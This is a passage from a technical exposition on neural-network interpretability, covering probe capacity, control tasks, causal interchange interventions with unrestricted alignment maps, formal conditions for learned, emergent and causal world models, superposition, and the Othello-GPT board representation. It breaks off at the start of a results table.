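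Real probes are imperfect, and this affected Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements. They trained powerful probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared the results with those for fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. BERT's embeddings identify the word, so in theory they cannot contain less information than fastText's. In English, a word's part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, which the probes reduced to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which would be impossible with perfect probes.

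BERT led on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. When the probes labeled the grammatical relation between two words, BERT led in all eleven, though never by more than about 12%. A probe trained on a limited number of examples measures how easy the information is to extract as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to study ease of extraction but did not define it.

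### What a linear probe can fit

Researchers usually measure ease of extraction by allowing only simple probes, most often linear ones. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. In two dimensions, the boundary between the "yes" points and the "no" points is a straight line, and in more dimensions it is called a hyperplane.

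Linear probes become more powerful as they read more coordinates. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible yes-or-no labellings, and a line can produce all of them. Four points at the corners of a square have sixteen, and a line can produce all but the two in which each corner matches the one diagonally opposite and differs from its neighbours.

In D dimensions, a hyperplane can produce every labelling of N points if N ≤ D + 1 and the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. The probe has D + 1 adjustable numbers, one for each coordinate plus the offset. Each label imposes one equation on them, and general position guarantees that the equations have a solution. For larger N, a counting result that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labellings a hyperplane can produce:

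2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With N = 4 and D = 2, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as for the square. When N = 2(D + 1), the formula gives exactly half of all labellings, and in high dimensions the proportion drops steeply beyond that point.

Now compare one layer with 4,096 activations and 32 such layers joined end to end:

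| Region | Coordinates | Most points for which every labelling is possible | Points for which half the labellings are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4,096 | 4,097 | 8,194 |
| 32 layers joined | 131,072 | 131,073 | 262,146 |

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 100,000 texts and trains a linear probe to recover the tosses from the network's activations. A perfect fit is practically impossible with one layer. With all 32 layers, which together have 131,072 coordinates, and points in general position, a perfect fit exists whatever the tosses were, even though they are unrelated to anything in the network. In a transformer, this counts only the activations at a single token, and the joined layers have 131,072,000 coordinates for a text of 1,000 tokens.

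The number of coordinates overstates a probe's power if some of them are redundant. For example, joining a layer to an exact copy of itself doubles the coordinates but makes no new labelling possible. The layers of a real network differ, but they overlap a good deal, so a probe might need extreme weights to exploit their differences. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits. However, the calculation does not depend on training, and the activations of a network with random weights may be just as well scattered.

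Li and colleagues make the same point about data that no network has processed. A table of how often words occur near one another gives each word a very long list of numbers, and they note that such lists almost certainly have a linear projection onto any model of moderate size, for trivial reasons. To compare regions of different sizes fairly, they suggest replacing the network with a random function whose output has as many coordinates as the region under study, which is 131,072 for 32 joined layers. If the same kind of probe does as well on the random function's output, its success on the network is poor evidence that the network has done anything interesting.

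Testing on held-out texts would expose the probe that fitted the coin tosses, because it would be right only half the time. A probe that predicts new cases much better than chance must have found a real regularity. But words recur from one text to the next, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise which ones are usually nouns and do well on sentences that weren't in its training data. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network had computed the part of speech or the probe had learned it for each word.

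### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

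They tested probes on ELMo, another early language model with context-dependent embeddings, using almost 40,000 sentences for training. They also ran an untrained network on ELMo's context-free word embeddings.

| Activations and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
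| ELMo layer 1, with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The three probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at reproducing random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to discourage networks from memorising, did not reliably help. Giving the probe far fewer hidden units did help, and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

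A probe on the untrained network comes within 0.3 points of one on ELMo's second layer at the real task. But it does better at the control task, which suggests that it relies more on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer must offer its probe something other than word identity. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught that layer nothing about parts of speech.

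Tasks that depend more on context distinguish the networks more clearly. In one, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. A simple probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the score on ELMo to 92.3%. But it scored slightly higher, 93.0%, on a control task with arbitrary rules, in which each word was randomly assigned to point to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence whenever it appeared.

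Control tasks have their own weaknesses. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a table with no learned parameters that looks up the tag each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether a control score measures only the probe.

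The toy problem shows why it might not. Suppose a network has four units, one for each value of d, and only the unit for the current value is on. A linear probe can read d perfectly. It can also learn any random relabelling of the four values perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. Yet the network represents d about as clearly as it could. The control task is easy because the network already separates the four values.

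One alternative is to measure how compactly we can describe the correct labels from the activations, counting the probe's complexity as well as its errors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) found that probes judged this way didn't need the careful tuning that Hewitt and Liang's did.

Control tasks are still used, and recent versions more closely match the shortcut they are meant to detect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that must keep track of something as they read a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control keeps each sequence of correct labels intact but pairs it with the wrong input. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes scored at least 99.97%. This is good evidence that the real probes had not just memorised their answers. A linear probe could not have computed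 the answer from the raw digits either, because no linear function of them distinguishes odd totals from even ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score fairly well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

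*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This inference doesn't help much for a whole network, because the input is part of the representation and may also encode the property. A control task estimates the probe's contribution, but estimating the input's contribution requires running the same kind of probe on the input alone. Li and colleagues require this comparison before they call a world model "learned", and they set separate conditions for "emergent" and "causal" ones.

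### Causal tests with unrestricted maps

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Causal tests are meant to avoid this by changing the activations and observing what happens to the output. But they also depend on a map between the network and what the researcher thinks it computes, and if any map is allowed, passing the test proves nothing.

Suppose a network receives four items, a left pair and a right pair, and must output "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm computes "left pair equal", then "right pair equal", and compares the two answers. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on a base input such as A, A, B, B, for which the correct answer is yes, and on a second input whose left pair doesn't match, such as A, B, C, C. They then take the activations that supposedly store "left pair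 equal" in the second run and copy them into the first. If those activations do store it, the output should change to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the output predicted by the algorithm.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the values of some of them, and translate back. The translation, called an alignment map, must be reversible. It is usually linear, but the general definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require this.

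Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is acceptable, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given a few assumptions:

- Countable inputs: we could list all the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
- No lost inputs: different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
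- Reachable outputs: for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.
- Enough room: the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- Competence: the network gives the correct answer for every input.

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. The heart of the proof is a way to build the map for one layer:

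1. Choose new coordinates so that each coordinate, on its own, identifies the entire input. Input 5 might become (5.1, 5.2) and input 8 might become (8.1, 8.2). Any variable in the algorithm is then a function of whichever coordinate we assign to it.
2. Swap the first coordinate. The result is (8.1, 5.2), a combination that no input produces, so step 1 has not yet determined which activations it translates back into.
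3. Translate it into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist because every output is reachable, and there are enough of them to give each combination its own.

The map therefore already contains the answer for every possible swap, and the rest of the network only has to pass it on. As with an unrestricted probe, the success comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They also stress that the theorem proves only that such a map exists, so training might not find one.

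Their experiments suggest that something similar often happens in practice. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs until they were more than 99% accurate. When they used a linear map, agreement with the algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the relevant variables were no longer there. But a flexible nonlinear map gave close to perfect agreement in every layer. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% agreement on untrained networks, compared with about 50% for guessing.

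The theorem assumes competence, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, and only the experiments support this result. Even with the flexible maps, agreement with another algorithm, which copies the first item and works out everything else later, stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity, because the first item does seem to be present in the activations.

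They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a flexible map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. For randomly initialised models, the alignment was perfect.

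As training progressed, the map could be simpler. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map achieved near-perfect agreement from the start, while simpler nonlinear maps did so only later. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its agreement rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. We therefore learn little about a network from perfect agreement unless we also know how complex a map it took.

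This gives some support to researchers who use only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps escape the theorem. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. In some cases even the linear map agreed with the algorithm more often than the network got the answer right, so the map may have been learning part of the task itself.

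Another possible defence is to test generalisation more strictly. In the main experiments, the maps worked on new sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, agreement was low. A map that had captured how the network handles names in general should have worked on the new ones too. As with Hewitt and Liang's probes, held-out examples are a weak check if they share too much with the training data.

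Sutter and colleagues recount an earlier disagreement about causal tests. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping part of a layer can change the output by activating a parallel pathway, without acting on the feature that researchers believe they control. Wu and colleagues replied that such "illusions" may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps and depend on the definition of causality. That dispute concerns linear maps, so restricting tests to linear maps doesn't settle every question about what a swap has changed.

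Causal tests also become easier to pass as the swapped region grows. In the experiments with small networks, agreement increased with the number of coordinates swapped for each variable. If we replace the state of an entire layer through which everything must pass with its state for a second input, the network gives its answer to the second input. In the toy problem, replacing all of the look-up controller's internal state for d = 1 with its state for d = 3 makes it output 1, the correct action for d = 3. Any algorithm would give the same output if the variable we claim to have swapped determines the action by itself. Every controller that computes the right action from its present reading would therefore pass without a special map, so the swap tests only whether the controller chooses the right action.

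## Conditions that exclude trivial world models

Probes and causal tests are too easy to pass when researchers can choose any map or region. Li and colleagues try to prevent this in their definition of a world model, which limits the maps in advance and adds conditions to exclude models that follow trivially from the network's data or task.

### The basic definition

The definition starts with a world W, which may be anything on which we can define a function. An observation function α turns the world's state into the network's input X. The network's computation has two stages, f₁ from X to an internal region Z and f₂ from Z to the output Y. (In the toy problem, Z was the outcome. Here it is always a region of the network.)

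Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room, α is the robot's camera, X is the camera's image, and Y is the signals to the motors. The candidate model M is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. Z contains M if there is a map φ₁ from W to M and a map g from Z to M such that

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. On the left, somebody looks at the room and marks the robot's position on the plan. On the right, the camera takes a picture, the network processes it, and g reads a position from the activations. The two positions have to agree. Real networks seldom satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, which they treat as evidence for a model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

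Both maps must belong to classes of simple functions that researchers fix in advance. Without limits, we could choose any g and define φ₁ as the right-hand side of the equation, so every network would have a world model. Limiting g alone doesn't solve this. The sum of the third and seventh activations is a simple function of Z, and it would count as a model of whatever feature of the living room produced that sum, even if nobody could say what the feature was. Limiting φ₁ alone doesn't work either, because g could then be a second vision system that finds the robot by itself. Its success would show that the image contained the robot's position and that f₁ preserved it, which, as Li and colleagues note, is largely a fact about the data.

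Researchers usually choose linear functions for g. The class for φ₁ is harder to define, because nobody has a mathematical description of, for example, a living room. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, a class they admit is somewhat vague. In practice, this often means whatever human labellers can judge.

One useless model still qualifies. Let g multiply every activation by zero, and let φ₁ assign zero to every state of the world. Both maps are as simple as possible, and the equation holds for any network. The golfer's fixed putter angle satisfied Conant and Ashby's theorem in the same way.

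### Learned models

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple map computes it directly from the input. In symbols, no simple h satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x. This excludes the all-zero model, because h can also multiply the input by zero. It also excludes models that were already in the data.

Such models are common in language. Counts of which words appear near one another already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from a language model's activations. According to Li and colleagues, concluding that this world model is learned would take more work.

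Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a comparison close to the one they asked for, using the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. He replaced the network's activations with static word vectors, which summarise which words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text. A word's vector is the same wherever the word appears, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Linear probes on these vectors explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates and 42–57% of the variation in years of death for names they had not been trained on. Probes on the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B explained about 88% and 78%, respectively.

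Averaged word vectors are identical for two places called Paris, so Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. For the names that had one, these explained 79% of the variation in coordinates and 80% in years of death, compared with about 90% and 82% for Llama-2. The comparison slightly favors the article vectors, because the right Paris has already been selected for them, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from the name. Llama-2 also had a smaller median error, 758 km against 2,448 km. But most of its advantage over the averaged word vectors came from getting the country or century right.

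*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why a method as simple as linear probing works. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. The paper proves that this regularity is enough to produce maps and timelines that linear probes can read in word-embedding models, and it finds similar patterns in larger models.

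A linear probe on averaged word vectors is a linear function of the proportion of each word in a name, so it is a fair candidate for h. Taken literally, the learned condition is even harder for a language model to satisfy. If the input has a separate coordinate for each word, a linear map can assign any latitude to any one-word name. Some linear map from the input therefore reproduces whatever a probe reads from the network for those names. Finding its coefficients would require an atlas or a great deal of text, but the definition requires that no such map exist, however hard it would be to find. Testing on unseen names, as Barenholtz did, is more useful because it shows which maps a researcher could find from limited examples.

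### A system seen through a window of observations

Li and colleagues give a second example of a model that is already present in the data. Suppose the world is a system of n variables that changes by a smooth rule, and the network receives a single number from it at each step. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, any window of 2n + 1 successive observations is usually a faithful image of the entire system, meaning that it merges no two states and we can translate smoothly between it and the original. So if a researcher trains the network to predict the next number and finds such an image in a hidden layer, the image may not be a product of the training.

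The angle of a pendulum at one moment doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two angles in quick succession do. Similarly, in the discrete toy problem, when a sensor showed only whether the disturbance d was low or high, the last two readings together identified d.

*Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega, 2021) gives the exact conditions for the theorem. The system's possible states must form a smooth, bounded space of some dimension q, and its rule must be reversible and twice differentiable. Only finitely many states may repeat within 2q steps, and those that do must meet a further technical condition. Under these conditions, a window of 2q + 1 observations is a faithful image of the system's states for almost any choice of what to measure. The exceptions include an instrument that always reads zero.

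Grigoryeva and colleagues then prove something more awkward for anyone who finds such an image inside a network. They consider recurrent systems of the form

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + C zₜ,

where zₜ is the latest observation and xₜ is the hidden state. If the hidden state has at least 2q + 1 coordinates and we draw A and C at random from a suitable range, the hidden state is almost surely a faithful image too. So the image may be in Z before any training. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (2026) studies the same kind of system and gives a condition on the matrix that relates windows of inputs to windows of hidden states.

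These theorems guarantee a faithful image, but recovering the hidden variables from a window may take a complicated nonlinear map. A model could therefore count as learned under the linear standard even though the raw data contain all the same information.

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, measured how readable the image is. They trained one-layer networks to predict one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and used probes to recover the other two. Before training, these two variables were much easier to recover from recurrent networks than from transformers. Training made them easier to recover from both, and the transformers gradually approached the recurrent networks. Networks also tended to predict better when a linear probe could recover more from them, with a correlation of 0.56. Training therefore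 makes the image more readable, even if the image would exist without it. To apply the learned condition, we would also have to fit the same linear probe to the raw window.

### Emergent and causal models

A world model is *emergent* if no comparably simple map h recovers it from the output, that is, if no such h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z). This condition excludes, for example, sentiment found in the hidden layers of a network trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, because the task almost forces it to be there. Li and colleagues use "emergent" in this sense, whereas many researchers use it for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

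The sentiment neuron is a less obvious case. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found it in a recurrent network with 4,096 units that they trained on Amazon reviews. The neuron alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, and all 4,096 units together reached only 92.88%. The network outputs probabilities for the next character, which are presumably a poor guide to whether the writer liked the product, so the internal model looks emergent.

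A model can be learned and emergent without affecting the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore add two causal conditions. The model is *causally complete* if its value fixes the whole output, meaning that some map φ₂ satisfies

φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z).

They think this is possible for networks that do small artificial tasks, such as addition mod n, but unlikely for ChatGPT. A partial causal model only has to determine one aspect of the output, which we choose. That aspect must vary from input to input, or any model would determine it.

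For the sentiment neuron, the aspect is the sentiment of the text the network generates. The researchers fixed the neuron at one of two values, and the sentiment changed accordingly. (Radford and colleagues give these values as −1 and 1, not 0 and 1 as Li and colleagues report.) The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, so the neuron is a partial and approximate causal model.

Interventions matter because the causal equation could hold for every real input by coincidence. Suppose a controller stores two copies of d and uses only the second to choose its action. The first copy predicts the action perfectly for every real input, but changing that copy has no effect on the action. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no input produces.

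A causal effect doesn't show that the model is in only one place. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained sentiment classifiers on the same network's activations. On short film reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with every neuron, 91.87% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 neurons was usually more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. These results show that a great deal of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network. They don't contradict the causal finding, because they come from separate classifiers and not from the text the network wrote.

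Li and colleagues expect to find at most *local* world models in general-purpose systems, meaning models that work only for some states of the world. For example, a language model might track the objects in one kind of simple story using a representation that explains nothing about how it handles other text. A model may also fail to use a representation it has. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the representations probes find may not be accessible to the model for later predictions.

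### The conditions applied to a whole network

Li and colleagues take Z to be a cut through the network, such as one layer, and don't apply their conditions to the network as a whole. To apply them to the whole network, let Z consist of the input, all the hidden activations and the output. Then f₁ calculates all of these from the input, and f₂ picks out the output. Assume that a simple map may ignore some of its coordinates, as linear maps can.

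If a simple map computes M from the input X, g can apply that map to the part of Z that holds the input and ignore the rest. The whole network then contains M, whatever its weights are. But the same map gives M directly from X, so M isn't learned. Likewise, if a simple map computes M from the output, the whole network contains M, but M isn't emergent.

| Where a simple map can find M | Whole network contains M | Learned | Emergent |
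|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input and output | Yes | No | No |
| A hidden layer only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the case in the last row meets both conditions, and its hidden layer would have met them by itself, so treating the whole network as the candidate adds nothing.

If M is all of Z, so that g leaves Z unchanged, then φ₂ can be f₂ itself, and M is causally complete for every network, trained or untrained. This M usually counts as learned and emergent too, because no linear map from the input can reproduce the hidden activations of a nonlinear network, and the output doesn't determine everything that came before it. Only the restriction on φ₁ excludes this M. Nobody could look at a living room and write down every activation in the robot's network, so the map from W to M isn't simple.

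Taking the whole network as Z has the opposite effect on a model in a hidden layer, which then cannot pass the causal test. Z already contains the output and f₂ only picks it out, so changing a hidden activation without changing the stored output has no effect on what f₂ returns. To test whether the hidden model affects the output, we have to choose a Z that excludes the output and let the later layers recalculate it.

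A whole network can also meet the learned and emergent conditions even though no part of it does. One example is an alarm that sounds only when two windows are both open. Its inputs a and b are 1 for an open window and 0 for a closed one. A single hidden unit u is 1 if both are open, and the output copies u. Let M be whether exactly one window is open.

| a | b | Hidden unit u and output | a + b − 2u | Exactly one open |
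|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The linear map a + b − 2u recovers M exactly from the whole network. No linear function of a and b alone can recover it, because the four cases are the corners of a square and M has the same value at opposite corners. M can't be recovered from the output either, since the output is 0 both when no window is open and when one is. So M is learned and emergent, although the probe, not the network, computes whether exactly one window is open, by combining the input with the hidden unit.

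The causal conditions exclude this model. M is "no" when both windows are closed and when both are open, but the alarm sounds only in the second case, so M doesn't determine whether it sounds. A layer that carried a and b along with u would have the same problem. The whole network always has this problem, because it always makes the input available to combine with later activations.

### The counter's two possible inputs

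The original counter from the toy problem reads d once at the start, then adds one at each step. Let M be the current value of d, which g reads directly from the stored number c. The model is causally complete because c determines the action, −c (mod 4). Whether the model is learned depends on what we count as the input.

Suppose the input is only what reaches the counter at the present step. After the first step, this input is blank. No function of a blank input can give d, so the counter's model is learned. The look-up controller's model is not learned, because its input is d itself. This result matches the intuition that only the counter models the disturbance, but it stretches the definition, in which the input determines Z, because a blank input is compatible with all four values of c.

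The definition therefore requires the full history as the input. Li and colleagues do this for recurrent networks, building Z from the whole sequence. The counter's history is the starting value and t blank steps, and d is the starting value plus t (mod 4). Anybody could work this out in a few seconds, so if "simple" means "easy for a person to describe", the model isn't learned.

By the linear standard, computing d is nontrivial, because d is not a linear function of the starting value and the number of steps. With a start of 0 and no steps, d = 0. Raising the start to 1 adds 1, and taking three steps instead adds 3. A linear function would then give 4 for a start of 1 followed by three steps, but the true value is 0. Giving each starting value its own coordinate doesn't make d linear, because the effect of a step would still depend on the starting value.

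| Controller and input | Learned | Emergent, if h may relabel the actions | Causally complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | No | No | Yes |
| Counter, present input only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counter, full history, linear maps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counter, full history, any rule easy to describe | No | No | Yes |

Neither controller's model is emergent, because anyone who sees the action can tell what d is. For instance, an action of 3 means that d = 1. Under perfect control, the action must reveal the disturbance whenever different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same action, as they do here. In such cases, a regulator's model can be emergent only if no simple map recovers the disturbance from the regulator's actions. The emergence condition therefore tends to exclude the information that control requires.

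### Whether the conditions are too flexible or too strict

The counter's changing verdict supports the objection that "simple" is a choice. The sentiment neuron raises the same problem in a real network. Li and colleagues let g read only a single coordinate of Z. The matching maps from the input would read a single character of the review, which can't reveal its sentiment, so the model is learned. But Radford and colleagues also report that a classifier using counts of words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the film reviews, only 0.43 points below the neuron. On a larger collection of business reviews, a linear classifier using 500,000 common phrases scored 95.64%, slightly more than the 95.22% from all 4,096 units. If such classifiers count as simple, it is doubtful that much of the model is learned. (Accuracy is only a rough test, since h has to reproduce the neuron's value and not the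 human labels.)

Fixing the class of maps in advance, as Li and colleagues require, stops researchers from changing it until they get the verdict they want, but leaves open which class to fix. The most useful response is to report the class as part of the finding, because others can check whether something is "linearly readable from this layer but not from word counts", whereas "learned" alone is too vague to check. Barenholtz similarly recommends that researchers studying language models report how much better a probe does on the network than on static vectors, and whether it finds a different kind of structure or only sorts items more finely.

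One objection to the emergent condition is that it excludes networks trained to output the state of the world. Suppose engineers train a robot's network to report its position on the floor plan. Its middle layers might compute the position from the camera image, and the later layers might depend on it. The model would be learned and causal, but not emergent, because the network also outputs the position. If the engineers then replaced the last layer with one that drives the motors, the same activations might count as an emergent model, so the label depends on what comes after Z as well as on what Z contains.

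This is a good reason not to treat emergence as a requirement for having a model, and the definition doesn't force us to. Li and colleagues introduce the term "emergent" to indicate that learning a world model wasn't part of the task. That condition is needed when asking whether predicting characters can lead a network to represent sentiment, but not when an engineer asks whether the robot's middle layers represent its position.

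## Finding the relevant part when representations are distributed

An engineer who trains a network to report a robot's position can start looking for that position in the layers just before the output. A network trained only to predict the next word has no such obvious starting point. Nobody could test every set of neurons, because a single layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The network also may not store separate pieces of information in separate neurons.

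### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents. In a distributed representation, each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and each pattern as a direction in that space.

Distribution alone makes it inconvenient, but not impossible, to isolate a feature. Suppose two neurons hold the values a + b and a − b. We can't read a or b from either neuron alone, but half their sum is a and half their difference is b. The directions for a and b are perpendicular, so we can change one feature without disturbing the other.

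Superposition is harder to deal with, because the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, some of the features' directions must overlap. For example, a security system might use two neurons to record three rare events, with directions 120 degrees apart:

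fire = (1, 0), flood = (−0.5, 0.87), burglary = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations are the sum of the directions for the features that are present. To read a feature, we multiply the activations by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

| Events | Two neurons | Totals for fire, flood, burglary | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
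| Fire | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Flood | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Fire and flood | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The system works perfectly for one event at a time. Two events weaken each other's readings, and three cancel out, so the system is useful only if events rarely coincide. No neuron responds only to floods, and a value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean a flood or a burglary. The directions aren't fully separable either, because erasing the fire direction by setting the first neuron to zero also lowers the reading for a flood or a burglary from 1 to 0.75.

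In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features in this way. As the features became rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same neurons, using nearly perpendicular directions (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025, gives the equations). The nonlinear step, which turns negative totals into zeros, helps greatly. Without it, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as the square of the number of active features. A linear probe may therefore miss a feature that the network's own nonlinear layers can read.

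*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes these small networks as proof that superposition happens in at least some situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a hypothesis for large language models. Whether or not superposition happens in them, the part we are looking for may be a set of directions, or the subspace they span, which is the set of all points we can reach by combining them. Sutter and colleagues note that a set of neurons is a special case of a subspace.

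### A board inside Othello-playing transformers

The best-known candidate for the relevant part is a representation of a game board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that a transformer trained on two games with different rules represents both boards using largely the same directions. We therefore can't assume that a network represents each thing it models in a separate region.

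Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, with 512 activations per layer, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. This network, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. It can't have simply memorised games, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

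The moves so far determine the board, so the whole network carries complete information about the board even before training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested how well probes could read the board from a single layer. Probes with one hidden layer misread 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes misread at least 20% at every layer, only slightly better than on the untrained network.

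Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With this change, linear probes were right about 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 75% for black and white. Probes on an untrained network scored about 35%, but this is a weak baseline, because answering "empty" for every square would have been right about 53% of the time in the 2022 data. A more demanding baseline, which guesses the most common state of each square at each point in the game, scored 61.8%.

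Whether a square on this board is empty is also easy to read from the input. A square is occupied once somebody has played there, so its emptiness is a linear function of the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads supply nearly all this information. If a learned model must not be easy to read from the input, only the colours of the discs count.

Both groups also tested whether the network uses the board. They changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board. They counted one error for each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it failed to predict.

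| Source | Change to the board | Errors per position, no intervention | Errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
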